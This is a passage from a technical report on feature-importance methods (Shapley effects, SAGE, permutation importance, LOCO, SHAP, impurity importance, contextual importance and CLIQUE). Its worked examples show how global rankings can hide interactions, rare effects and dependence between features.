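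Covert and colleagues' SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the same averaging to the reduction in prediction error. With squared error and the best possible model, a feature's SAGE value is its Shapley effect before division by the variance. With cross-entropy, SAGE divides up the information that the features provide about the outcome. In the exclusive-or example, each feature provides 0 bits alone and 1 bit once the other is known, so each receives half a bit.

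The number of subsets doubles with every additional feature, so Covert and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling random orders of the features. They propose stopping the sampling when the largest standard error is a small fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They define the score with conditional replacement, but their algorithm uses marginal replacement for convenience.

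Casalicchio and colleagues used a simulation to compare double counting an interaction with dividing it equally between its features. The outcome was x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 plus noise, with independent, standard normal features. Each of the four terms has a variance of 1, so the terms containing x1 have a total variance of 2, compared with 1 for x3. Giving x1 only half of the interaction would reduce its total to 1.5. They trained four models and computed scores on 500 test sets. For the models that could represent interactions, x1 and x2 were about twice as important as x3 by permutation importance and about 1.5 times as important by a Shapley-based score. For a linear model without interactions, all three features had equal scores.

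Covert and colleagues write that SAGE accounts for interactions properly, where earlier methods do not. This is true in the sense that SAGE neither drops interactions nor counts them twice, but its scores don't show whether there are any. The sum x1 + x2, the product x1x2 on [0,1] and the same product on [−1,1] all have Shapley effects of 1/2 and 1/2, although interactions account for none of the variance in the sum, a seventh of it in the first product and all of it in the second. The gap between a feature's total and first-order indices is more informative here, since it equals the interaction share in each case.

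### The switch model

To decompose the switch model, with its features again uniform between −1 and 1, let s be +1 when x3 is positive and −1 otherwise. Then

f = x1/2 + x2/2 + s·x1/2 − s·x2/2.

Each of these four terms has a variance of 1/12, a quarter of the total variance of 1/3. The first two terms are the main effects of x1 and x2, and the others are the interactions of x3 with x1 and with x2. There is no main effect of x3, because a positive x3 doesn't make the prediction higher or lower on average. The scores follow by addition:

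| Model | Feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product on [0,1] | x1 and x2, each | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1/18 |
| Product on [−1,1] | x1 and x2, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/9 |
| Switch | x1 and x2, each | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Switch | x3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

x3 has no importance under the first-order index, two thirds of x1's importance under the Shapley effect, and the same importance as x1 under the total index or permutation importance.

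All of these numbers are correct. Someone who observed only x3 could do no better than predict the average every time. Dropping x3 when all three features are available removes half of the explained variance, the same as dropping x1. The Shapley effect averages x3's contribution over these two situations and the ones in between, where x3 is added to x1 or x2 alone. This average is harder to act on, because someone deciding whether to measure x3 normally knows which other features are available.

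### Mean absolute SHAP values

Many analysts rank features by their average absolute SHAP value. For each observation, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* derives this formula for SHAP values with marginal replacement and points out that the terms can have opposite signs, so they can cancel before analysts take the absolute value.

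In its example, the model is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These cancel, so the SHAP value of x1 is zero and this case adds nothing to the global score of x1, although the model uses x1 both on its own and in the interaction.

Cancellation also affects the product model on [0,1]. The SHAP value of x1 is

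(x1 − 1/2)/2 + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)/2 = (x1 − 1/2)(x2 + 1/2)/2.

The SHAP value of x1 has an average absolute value of 1/8. The main effect, (x1 − 1/2)/2, has the same average absolute value, so the interaction adds nothing to the score. The interaction strengthens the main effect when x2 is above 1/2 and weakens it by the same amount, on average, when x2 is below 1/2. If the features instead range from −1 to 1, x1 has no main effect. Its SHAP value is then x1·x2/2, and the average absolute value, again 1/8, comes entirely from the interaction.

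In the switch model, the SHAP value of x1 is three quarters of x1 when x3 is positive. When x3 is negative, x1 cannot affect the prediction, but its SHAP value is still a quarter of x1. The average absolute value is 1/4, again the same as for the main effect alone. For x3 it is 1/6, so x3 comes last. The resulting 3:3:2 ratio for x1, x2 and x3 matches the Shapley effects, but the two scores need not agree in other models, because SHAP importance averages absolute values and Shapley effects divide up a variance.

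*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* suggests taking the absolute value of each term before adding them up. In the product model on [0,1], each feature would then score 5/32, which is 1/8 for its main effect plus 1/32 for its half of the interaction. A chart can also show the terms separately. For the function x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4, ordinary SHAP importance ranked x1 and x3 equal first, above x2 and x4. Separate bars showed that x1 had only a main effect, x3 had both a main effect and interactions, and x2 and x4 had only interactions.

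In a model of bicycle rentals, the same method showed that the working-day feature had no main effect but interacted with other features. On working days, people rented more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The authors concede that their score lacks the kind of theoretical justification that supports Shapley values. The score also requires estimating every interaction term, which is feasible only if the model combines just a few features at a time.

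### Impurity importance in random forests

Random forests offer a score that needs no shuffling or retraining. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly by asking whether some feature exceeds a threshold, and it chooses splits that make the outcomes within each group more alike. Impurity importance, also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI), credits each feature with the improvement from its own splits:

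MDI_j = Σ p_A·Δ_A,

where the sum runs over all splits on feature j, p_A is the fraction of cases that reach the split, and Δ_A is the resulting drop in variance. The forest's score is the average over its trees.

Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that impurity-based importance works well for additive models with independent features, where each feature's score approaches the variance of its own contribution. He also found that the score is ill-defined when features interact, because it depends on how the tree is built.

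If x1 and x2 are fair coin flips, the output of the AND rule has a variance of 3/16. A tree that splits on x1 first removes 1/16, and then splitting on x2 among the cases with x1 = 1 removes the other 2/16. So x2 scores twice as high as x1, although the rule treats them identically. A tree that starts with x2 gives the opposite result. The feature split first is scored only on its main effect, while the second feature's score also includes the interaction. In a forest with equal numbers of both trees, each feature averages 1.5/16, which is its Shapley effect times the variance. Scornet likewise concludes from a multiplicative model that averaging many trees is essential for a stable score when features interact.

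*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) shows that impurity importance equals a Shapley value under certain conditions. The switch model illustrates why conditions are necessary. Suppose all three features are coin flips, which leaves the shares in the table above unchanged, and each tree grows until it predicts perfectly. If each split uses one feature chosen at random, all orders are equally likely and the shares equal the Shapley effects of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

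But suppose that each split uses the best feature available. Splitting on x3 first has no benefit, so every tree starts with x1 or x2. After that, x3 and the remaining feature are equally good choices. If the trees break ties at random, the shares are 5/16 for x1, 5/16 for x2 and 3/8 for x3. The switch, x3, now ranks first because the trees never use it for the first split, where it would get no credit.

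So changing the number of features the forest considers at each split can move x3 from last place to first without changing the predictions. Scornet gives the default for regression as a third of the features, which would be one feature in this example. He also warns against computing the score from trees grown until each leaf contains a single observation, because the later splits then fit noise. Impurity importance also favours features with many categories.

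### When features are also correlated

When features are correlated, the usual relations between these scores no longer hold, even without any interaction. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. x1 alone explains 95 percent of the variance, because it also carries information about x2. Removing x1 from the full model loses only 5 percent, because x2 carries much of the same information. The total index of x1, 0.05, is far below its first-order index, 0.95, so the gap between them no longer measures interaction. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* describes this as an ambiguity, because the share that an interaction contributes can be negative when inputs are dependent.

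Permutation importance and LOCO also give different values. Shuffling x1 in this model raises the squared error by 2, whatever the correlation. Retraining without x1 raises it by 1 minus the squared correlation, which is only 0.19 here. Bénard and colleagues show that, in general, dependence between features adds a term to permutation importance that has no clear interpretation and that interactions can amplify. They propose Sobol-MDA, a version that makes a trained forest ignore all splits on the feature and recomputes its predictions from the training data. It estimates how much accuracy would fall if the forest were retrained without the feature, and takes much less computation than retraining.

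This difference helps explain the conflicting rankings for daily bike rentals at the start of the report. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features LOCO ranks highly provide information that the others lack, while the top five by permutation importance tend to share information with other features, or may be unrelated to rentals.

LOCO itself still combines several things in one number. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split it into three parts:

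LOCO_j = standalone contribution + interaction surplus − main-effect dependence.

The standalone contribution is the variance that feature j explains by itself. The interaction surplus is how much more variance the full model explains than the best model that adds a function of feature j to a function of all the other features. The dependence part is the remainder, which reflects overlap or conflict between the contributions of feature j and the other features.

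They illustrate the split with two yes-or-no features: whether a student did the homework and whether the student studied for at least ten hours. Half the students did the homework, half studied for ten hours, and the two features agree for three quarters of students. Suppose a student scores 7 points on an exam for doing at least one of the two, and −1 for doing neither. The points have a variance of 15, of which each feature alone explains 9. The LOCO score for homework is therefore 15 − 9 = 6. Its three parts are a standalone contribution of 9, an interaction surplus of 3 and a deduction of 6 for dependence.

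Dependence between features can also raise an importance score. In another of their examples, homework is worth 4 points and a review session 2 points, with no interaction, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Students who attended have the same average score as those who didn't, because fewer of them did their homework. Attendance alone explains none of the variance, yet its LOCO score is 0.75, a quarter of the total variance of 3. This pattern could easily be mistaken for an interaction, because attendance helps predict the score only when homework is also known.

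Interactions and dependence can cancel exactly. König and colleagues compare x1 + x2, with independent features, to x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2, with a correlation of 0.5. All features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, but in the second case an interaction surplus of 26 percent offsets a dependence of 26 percent. LOCO, leave-one-covariate-in and the Shapley effect depend only on the variance explained by sets of features, so they give the same scores in both cases once the variance is scaled to 1.

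Their main example with real data is predicting the median house price in each of 20,433 Californian districts. Longitude and latitude have the highest LOCO scores, but most of their importance comes from interactions rather than from what each predicts alone, because it takes both to pinpoint a location. Proximity to the ocean predicts prices well on its own, but it has a low LOCO score because longitude and latitude together can replace it.

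In a second dataset, on wine quality, residual sugar scores highly despite predicting little alone, this time because of dependence between features. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two features have opposite relationships with quality. The correlation between sugar and quality is −0.03 overall but averages 0.17 among wines of similar density. The split of a LOCO score shows how much of the score comes from interactions but not which features are involved, because it treats all the other features as one group. To identify density as the other feature, König and colleagues had to repeat the analysis for pairs of features.

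## When does a global ranking mislead?

A global importance score is an average, so it can be correct for a population and still describe few of the cases in it. It can dilute a large effect that exists only in a small group, cancel effects in opposite directions, or be the same for models that behave quite differently. The worked examples below again assume squared error and a model that predicts as well as possible.

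### Large effects in small groups

Suppose a hospital's model predicts f = 3·x1 + x2 for patients with a rare condition (x3 = 1) and f = x2 for everyone else. Here x1 is a blood test result and x2 is age, both rescaled to a standard normal distribution. One patient in ten has the condition, and the three features are independent.

The squared difference between two random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2. Shuffling age changes every prediction by such a difference, so age has a permutation importance of 2. Shuffling the blood test changes predictions only for patients with the condition, but by three times the difference, so its importance is 0.1 × 3² × 2 = 1.8. The same calculation within each group, with replacement values still coming from all patients, gives the other columns:

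| Feature | All patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (x2) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Blood test (x1) | 1.8 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Condition (x3) | 1.62 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The global ranking puts age just ahead of the blood test. But the test is nine times as important as age for the 10 percent of patients with the condition and has no importance for the other 90 percent, so the two features are not close in importance in either group.

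How much a score dilutes a rare effect depends on how it averages. If a share p of patients have the condition and the coefficient of the blood test is c instead of 3, the test's permutation importance is 2pc². The test then ranks level with age when c is 1/√p, which is 10 for a condition that affects one patient in a hundred. Average absolute SHAP values dilute the effect more, because they don't square it. They make the test pc times as important as age, so c would have to be 100 for the same condition. In the original example, the blood test scores 90 percent as much as age by permutation importance and 30 percent as much by average absolute SHAP value.

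Age and the blood test are nearly tied, and their order also depends on which patients are in the test set. In a test set of 1,000 patients, only about 100 contribute to the blood test's score, so that score is much noisier than age's. With a single shuffle per feature, the two would swap places in roughly a quarter of such test sets.

A feature can have a rare effect without interacting with any other feature. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that adds 20 to the prediction when x2 is among its most extreme 2 percent of values, whatever the other feature's value. A feature's score in each case is the average squared change in the prediction when plausible values replace the feature's own. The score for x2 is 392 in the extreme cases and 8 in all others, where a replacement has a 2 percent chance of being extreme and changing the prediction by 20. The global average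 is 15.68, about twice the score of an ordinary case and a twenty-fifth of the score of an extreme one.

In medical models, a feature that ranks low globally often matters a great deal for a few people. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues modelled the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 people, using 79 features from a US health survey. For many medical tests, the individual SHAP values had a long tail towards higher risk. They conclude that features with low global importance "can be extremely important for specific individuals". The tails never stretched towards lower risk, which they interpret as a sign that out-of-range measurements can lead to an unusually early death in many ways, but to an unusually long life in few.

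*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Complete Surgical Cytoreduction* describes a model that predicts whether surgeons can remove all visible tumour in advanced ovarian cancer. The blood marker CA-125 was not among the six most important features globally, yet in several cases a high value indicated that complete removal was not achievable.

Neither of these medical findings shows that interactions caused the tails, because a test result that is almost always normal has low average importance even in an additive model. In the hospital example, by contrast, blood test results have the same distribution in both groups of patients, but the context in which they matter is rare.

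### Effects in opposite directions

Dilution averages a large effect with many small ones. When effects have opposite signs, the average can lose an effect that is large in every single case. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 simulated observations of

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if X3 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and all three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Raising X2 by one unit lowers Y by 5 when X3 is negative and raises it by 5 when X3 is positive. The two effects are equally common and cancel out on average, as they did in the model x2·sign(x1).

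A boosted-tree model fitted to these data had an almost flat partial dependence curve for X2, but the individual ceteris-paribus profiles were roughly straight lines, some rising and some falling. A reader who saw only the partial dependence curve could wrongly conclude that X2 has no meaningful relationship with the prediction.

A ranking based on main effects would be just as wrong here. The first-order index is zero for X2 and X3 and 0.16 percent for X1, so X1 ranks first even though it has almost no influence on the output. Permutation importance avoids this mistake because it squares each change before averaging. It is 16.7 for both X2 and X3, and 0.03 for X1.

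Permutation importance has no sign, so it doesn't show that X2 raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it in others. If X2 were the dose of a drug, its high importance score would be correct, but a doctor who responded by raising the dose for everyone would harm half the patients.

Cancellation in real data is usually partial, which makes it harder to notice. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to the Boston housing data, which record the median home price in each census tract. The partial dependence curve for the age of a tract's homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight fall, but the profiles for individual tracts diverged by up to about 14 percent of the range of prices. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. Nearly all of these changes occurred at ages above about 60 on the dataset's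 scale, below which every tract's profile was flat.

Molnar and colleagues repeated the simulation with slopes of −6 and +6 and a random forest, and again found almost no average effect of X2. They suggest averaging the rising and falling profiles separately. Plotting the average prediction against X2 and X3 together also shows the reversal, if the analyst already suspects X3.

### Different patterns with the same average

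Even without dilution or cancellation, many different models can have the same global scores. Wang and colleagues use a version of the switch model in which all three features are standard normal and the prediction is x1 when x3 is positive and x2 otherwise. By the same measure as before, the local importance of each feature averages exactly 1. For x1, it is 1 + x1² when x3 is positive and 0 otherwise. For x2, it is 0 when x3 is positive and 1 + x2² otherwise. For x3, it is (x1 − x2)²/2.

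The additive model (x1 + x2 + x3)/√2 also gives every feature a score of 1. Its local importance is (1 + xj²)/2 for feature j, which is never below 0.5, so each feature matters in every case. In the switch model, either x1 or x2 is irrelevant in every case. Take a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1:

| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, this case | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive, this case | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
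| Either model, all cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two measures can always give the same global ranking and still rank features differently in most individual cases. Wang and colleagues compare their score with a local version of LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), which squares the gap between a prediction and the best prediction without the feature. With squared error and ideal models, the global average of their score is always twice that of LOCO, so the global rankings are identical. But in the model with the extreme 2 percent, the two measures ranked the features differently in about two thirds of cases.

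The two measures disagree because they treat ordinary values differently. When x2 is not extreme, the prediction is close to what we would expect without knowing x2, so local LOCO gives x2 a score of only 0.16. The other measure gives it 8, because x2 *could* have been extreme, and the prediction would then have been very different. The global ranking can't settle which measure to use, since someone who wants to know what made this prediction unusual may prefer the first, while someone who wants to know how risky it would be to guess x2 may prefer the second.

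A global average can be right even when the local scores behind it are wrong. In another of their examples, the prediction is x1, and the standard deviation of x1 is the absolute value of x2. The correct local importance of x1 is x1² + x2². Methods that assume the same spread everywhere give x1² + 1 instead, which is too high when x2 is near zero, where x1 barely varies, and too low when x2 is large. Since x2² averages 1, the errors cancel and both versions have a global average of 2. Checking that local scores average to a trusted global score is therefore a weak test of the local scores.

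### Bicycle rentals, hour by hour

The Bike Sharing dataset records rentals in Washington's Capital Bikeshare system, along with the weather and the calendar. A global ranking of its features can hide how their importance changes with the time and type of day. Wang and colleagues modelled 8,645 hourly records from 2011 with five features: hour, working day, temperature, humidity and season. The importance of temperature and humidity varied substantially over the day. The importance of the hour peaked sharply during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but these peaks were largely absent on other days.

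Individual scores also understated the importance of the weather. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, replacing temperature, humidity and season together changed predictions by much more than the sum of their separate scores. These features share information, so when only one is replaced, the other two limit which values are plausible. Overnight, both the joint score and the sum were small, perhaps partly because few people rent bicycles at night, so even a large percentage change is a small number of rentals.

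Herbinger and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model with ten features on hourly data from 2011 and 2012. As in the earlier model of bicycle rentals, the working-day feature contributed only through interactions. Counting interactions also changed the scores for hour, temperature and year, as well as the rankings.

Dividing the data by working day and time of day, with a method that searches for groups in which the scores agree, gave rankings that differed between groups. In the early morning, no feature mattered much. Later in the day, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days but less on working days. The average curves for the hour also differed, with rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

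These two analyses used different years, features and ways of replacing values, so their scores are not comparable. In both, however, the importance of the hour or temperature depended on the day and the time.

### How developers read an average

People who use importance rankings may already know this and allow for it. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers with experience of explanation tools. All ten used global rankings based on average absolute attributions somewhere in their work, although they knew the average could be a problem. Some mentioned that it misses features that rarely matter but have a large influence when they do.

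The researchers compared that average with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The *range* is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest values, which can reveal a few extreme cases. The *typical range* is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which ignores the most extreme cases but still picks up sizeable groups. The *frequency in the top three* is the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most influential.

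They applied these to a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, trained on US census data from 1994:

| Feature | Average absolute SHAP value | Among the top three features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.73 | 20% of people |
| Hours worked per week | 0.43 | 34% of people |

Capital gain ranks third by average influence because it strongly affects the predictions for a minority of people. Working hours have a smaller average influence but are a leading influence for many more people. Capital loss ranks eighth by average and second by range because a few people had unusually high losses. In a second model, which predicts mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore influences predictions for a larger group, while the red cell count's influence may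 come from outliers.

Seven of the ten developers took part in a second interview of about an hour. Each explored one of the two models, first in a notebook with the usual ranking and then in one that added the three others. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would do next to debug it.

Most of the seven participants concentrated on a few top features when they saw only the usual ranking. When they saw all four rankings, they became less sure of their earlier answers. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Five of the seven discussed looking for places where the rankings disagreed to find interesting behaviour or errors. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is unrealistic and probably meant the values were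 missing or mistyped.

The first notebook already included plots of every feature's full distribution of SHAP values, so the developers had most of the relevant information from the start, but they did not use it to temper their conclusions. This suggests that showing a detailed plot next to a simple ranking is not enough if readers take their answer from the ranking.

The evidence is limited, though. Only seven people took part, all of them experienced, and each saw a single model. They always saw the usual ranking first, and the notebooks told them what each ranking might be useful for. The study found that their descriptions became more cautious, but didn't measure whether they became more accurate. Several participants doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their normal work.

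### Decisions about a whole population

Global rankings answer some questions better than any local score. For example, a hospital might have to either give the blood test in the earlier example to everyone or stop using it. Without the test, the average squared error rises by 0.9, half of the permutation importance. That average is the right figure to weigh against the cost of testing everyone, no matter how unevenly patients benefit. The subgroup scores become useful if the hospital can also choose to test only patients with the condition, which would avoid 90 percent of the tests and lose no accuracy.

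Screening out unused features is also a global task, and averaging does no harm here if the score is suitable. A squared change in prediction can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the change is zero in practically every case. When features are independent, a feature with a total index of zero can therefore be removed. A first-order index of zero is not enough, as X2 in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues shows. The sample must also include the cases where the feature matters. If it matters for one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no such person.

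Other questions are about a model's average behaviour, such as which features a lender's model relies on most across all its decisions, or whether a model depends on something it shouldn't. The developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues used rankings to check that the top features were reasonable and to decide which to examine first. Lundberg and colleagues found that SHAP values averaged over a dataset were better than older global scores for tree models at detecting which features the outcome depends on. Molnar and colleagues advise stating the goal of an interpretation in detail before the analysis, because no single method suits every goal.

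### What to report next to a ranking

A ranking is less likely to mislead if it also shows what share of each score is due to interactions. In the hospital model, that share is 0 percent for age, 90 percent for the blood test and 100 percent for the condition. From these figures, a reader can tell that the score for age applies to everyone and that the other two need a closer look. A low share means that other features hardly alter a feature's effect, but the feature may still matter more in some cases than in others, since rare values can have large effects.

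Scores for subgroups show where a feature matters. They are easy to compute once the groups are chosen, and working days, age bands or diagnoses are often obvious candidates. Data can also be grouped by time. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of hospital procedure times on one year of data and tracked its performance over the next three. A feature recording atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the model's error at first, then gradually stopped helping and eventually made predictions worse. A single score for the whole period would have combined the feature's early benefit with its later harm.

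The spread of local scores is helpful when there are no obvious groups, but it needs a baseline. Wagner, in *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance*, simulated an outcome with no interactions, 5·x1 + 5·x2 + x3 plus noise, and found that the local importance of x2 still varied considerably. Cases with extreme values of x2 scored higher because a random replacement was likely to be further away. When Wagner added an interaction that doubled the effect of x2 in some cases, the plots looked similar at first glance to those without it.

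Comparing cases with the same value of a feature removes this source of variation. Lundberg and colleagues plot a feature's SHAP value against the feature itself, so that interactions appear as vertical scatter. In their mortality model, the SHAP value for the same blood pressure differed with age. In the hospital model, every patient whose age is one standard deviation above the mean has a SHAP value of 1 for age. For a blood test result equally far above the mean, the SHAP value is 1.65 for patients with the condition and 0.15 for those without it.

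## What do we learn by changing one feature of a single case?

The simplest way to make a local score reflect its context is to vary one feature while holding the case's other features fixed, as a ceteris-paribus profile does. Several measures do this, but they differ in which replacement values they try and how they turn the profile into a number. Either choice can change which feature ranks first.

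### Average distance and range

The score proposed in *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* is the average distance between a case's profile and its prediction:

oscillation_j(x) = E|f(Z, x_−j) − f(x)|,

where Z is a random replacement for feature j and x_−j holds the case's other values. In the product model on [0,1], we saw that the case (0, 1) has an oscillation of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. For any case, the score of x1 works out as x2·(x1² − x1 + 1/2). The factor x2 comes from the context, but the part in brackets depends on x1 itself. It is 1/2 at either end of the range and 1/4 in the middle, where random replacements are closer to the original value. So a feature with a typical value scores lower than it would with an extreme value in the same context.

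For Henry, the first-class passenger in the Titanic forest, gender has the highest oscillation, 0.337. This figure is the average change in the prediction over two values of gender. Setting gender to "male" changes nothing, because Henry is male, so setting it to "female" must change the prediction by 0.674. A woman with Henry's other details would have a predicted chance of survival of 92 percent, compared with his 25 percent.

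The number of siblings and spouses on board is the second most important feature for Henry, at 0.169, just ahead of age at 0.167. But this calculation gives every distinct value the same weight, even though most passengers had no siblings or spouse on board. Weighting each value by how often it occurs makes this feature relatively less important. The textbook recommends weighting by frequency when there are enough data to estimate the frequencies, and equal weighting when speed matters.

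Contextual importance measures the range of the predictions, not their average distance. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024) traces the idea to a method from 1992 for explaining the recommendations of decision support systems. As Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, defines it, contextual importance is the range of outputs obtained by varying one feature, divided by the range obtained by varying all of them:

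CI_j(x) = (max f − min f, varying only feature j) / (max f − min f, varying all features).

In the product model, the output can go from 0 to x2 when only x1 varies, and from 0 to 1 when both vary. The contextual importance of x1 is therefore x2, whatever the value of x1.

| Case (x1, x2) | Oscillation of x1 | Oscillation of x2 | Contextual importance of x1 | Contextual importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
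| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At (0.5, 1), the profile of x1 is twice as steep as that of x2, so x1 has the higher contextual importance. Their oscillations are equal, however, because x1 is in the middle of its range and x2 is at the end. Contextual importance suits someone who wants to know how much they could change the prediction by changing a feature. Oscillation is closer to a measure of the error caused by not knowing the feature's value.

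The range does not reflect how common each value is. In the earlier model that adds 20 to the prediction when x2 is among its most extreme 2 percent of values, varying x2 produces a range of 20 in every case, even though 98 percent of replacements leave an ordinary case unchanged. The range also depends on just the highest and lowest predictions, so a single extreme prediction can determine the score. Främling estimates the range by trying the feature's minimum, its maximum and some random values in between. The estimate is exact if the profile only rises or only falls, but it can miss a narrow peak in the middle.

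Främling distinguishes a feature's importance from its influence, which is measured against a reference level. When students' average grades are weighted by course credits, a course with many credits is important for everyone's average. Its influence on one student's average depends on how that student's grade in the course compares with a reference, such as the average grade of other students, and is zero if the two are equal.

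The same thing happens in the product model at (0.5, 0.5). The in-context effect of x1 is zero there, because replacements raise the prediction as much as they lower it, but its contextual importance is 0.5. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) describes this as a general problem for influence scores, which tend to be small for features with average values even when those features could change the prediction considerably.

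Neither contextual importance nor oscillation has a direction. Främling adds a second number, contextual utility, which is the position of the current prediction within the range. It is 0 if the feature has its least favourable value and 1 if it has its most favourable. At (0, 1), x1 has an importance of 1 and a utility of 0, so changing it could raise the prediction a lot. At (1, 1), both numbers are 1, and any change to x1 would lower the prediction.

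### Changes in error

The measures so far use only predictions. Casalicchio and colleagues instead compare each prediction with the true outcome. For case i, they replace feature j with the value from case k and record the change in error:

ΔL_ik = L(f(x_j from case k, other features from case i), y_i) − L(f(x_i), y_i),

where y_i is the true outcome and L the measure of error. Plotted against the replacement value, these changes form the case's individual conditional importance (ICI) curve. The average height of the curve is the case's local permutation importance.

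Here are the changes for x1 in a dataset of three cases, assuming squared error and outcomes that equal x1·x2 exactly:

| Case (x1, x2) | x1 set to 0 | x1 set to 1 | x1 set to 0.5 | Local importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.021 | 0.354 | 0.083 | 0.153 |

Each of the three rows is one ICI curve. The bottom row averages them at each replacement value and is called the partial importance curve. The number in the corner is the global permutation importance, computed over all pairs of cases.

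The table also shows why local scores average to the global one. With n cases, global importance is the sum of all n² entries divided by n². Averaging each row and then averaging those results gives the same number, as does starting with the columns, because the order of addition doesn't matter. This holds for any model and any measure of error. In the full population, the local importance of x1 is x2²·((x1 − 1/2)² + 1/12), which averages to 1/18, the permutation importance we found earlier.

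Casalicchio and colleagues recommend looking at the curves as well as the averages. The partial importance curve shows the values at which a feature matters more than its global score suggests. The individual curves can reveal suspicious cases that contribute a large part of that score.

Using the true outcome has a cost when the model's prediction is wrong. Let e be the true outcome minus the prediction. With squared error, the local score works out as

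average squared change in the prediction − 2·e·(average change in the prediction).

For x1 at (0, 1), the average squared change is 1/3 and the average change is 1/2. If the outcome is 0.5 above the prediction, the score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. A random value of x1 would on average have given a better prediction for this case, so x1 has negative importance even though it is the only feature that could change the prediction. If e averages to zero in every context, the second term disappears from the global score but remains in the scores of individual cases.

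An analyst looking for the causes of a model's mistakes may want that term, but someone explaining a prediction usually doesn't, and often can't compute it because the true outcome is unknown. For example, a bank that refuses a loan will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### CLIQUE

Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, developed a more stable error-based score, CLIQUE. For case i and feature j, it is

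V_ij = (1/M)·Σ_m L(f(x_i with feature j set to q_m), y_i) − L(f(x_i), y_i),

where q_1 to q_M are quantiles of the feature, running from its minimum to its maximum. They use 25 quantiles and absolute error, which is less sensitive to extreme cases than squared error.

The formula differs from local permutation importance in two ways. First, it uses the same fixed grid of replacement values for every case instead of drawing values at random. In tests that changed only the choice of values, random replacements gave much more variable scores than the grid, whose scores stabilized at about 15 to 20 values. Second, it uses errors from cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each without one of the parts. Each case is scored by the model trained without it, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors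 on new data.

If feature j can't change the prediction for case i, every term in the sum equals the original error and V_ij is exactly zero. Bladen and colleagues tested how nearly this holds for models fitted to data, using three simulations with 400 training cases each and features independent and uniform between −1 and 1:

- **AND:** the outcome is 1 if v1 and v2 are both above −1/3, and 0 otherwise. When v2 is below −1/3, which happens in a third of cases, v1 is irrelevant.
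- **Corners:** the outcome is 1 if v1 is positive and v2 is more than 1/4 away from zero. v1 is irrelevant in a quarter of cases and v2 in half.
- **Switch:** the outcome is v1 if v3 is positive and v2 otherwise, plus a little noise.

They used a random forest for AND and the switch, and a neural network for Corners. To compare the methods, they divided each method's scores by its largest absolute score. They then averaged the absolute scores over the cases where the feature is irrelevant, so that a perfect result is zero. These are the averages over 50 repetitions:

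| Simulation | LIME | SHAP | CLIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, v1 | 0.411 | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| Corners, v1 | 0.867 | 0.358 | 0.037 |
| Corners, v2 | 0.599 | 0.164 | 0.010 |
| Switch, v1 | 0.280 | 0.168 | 0.043 |

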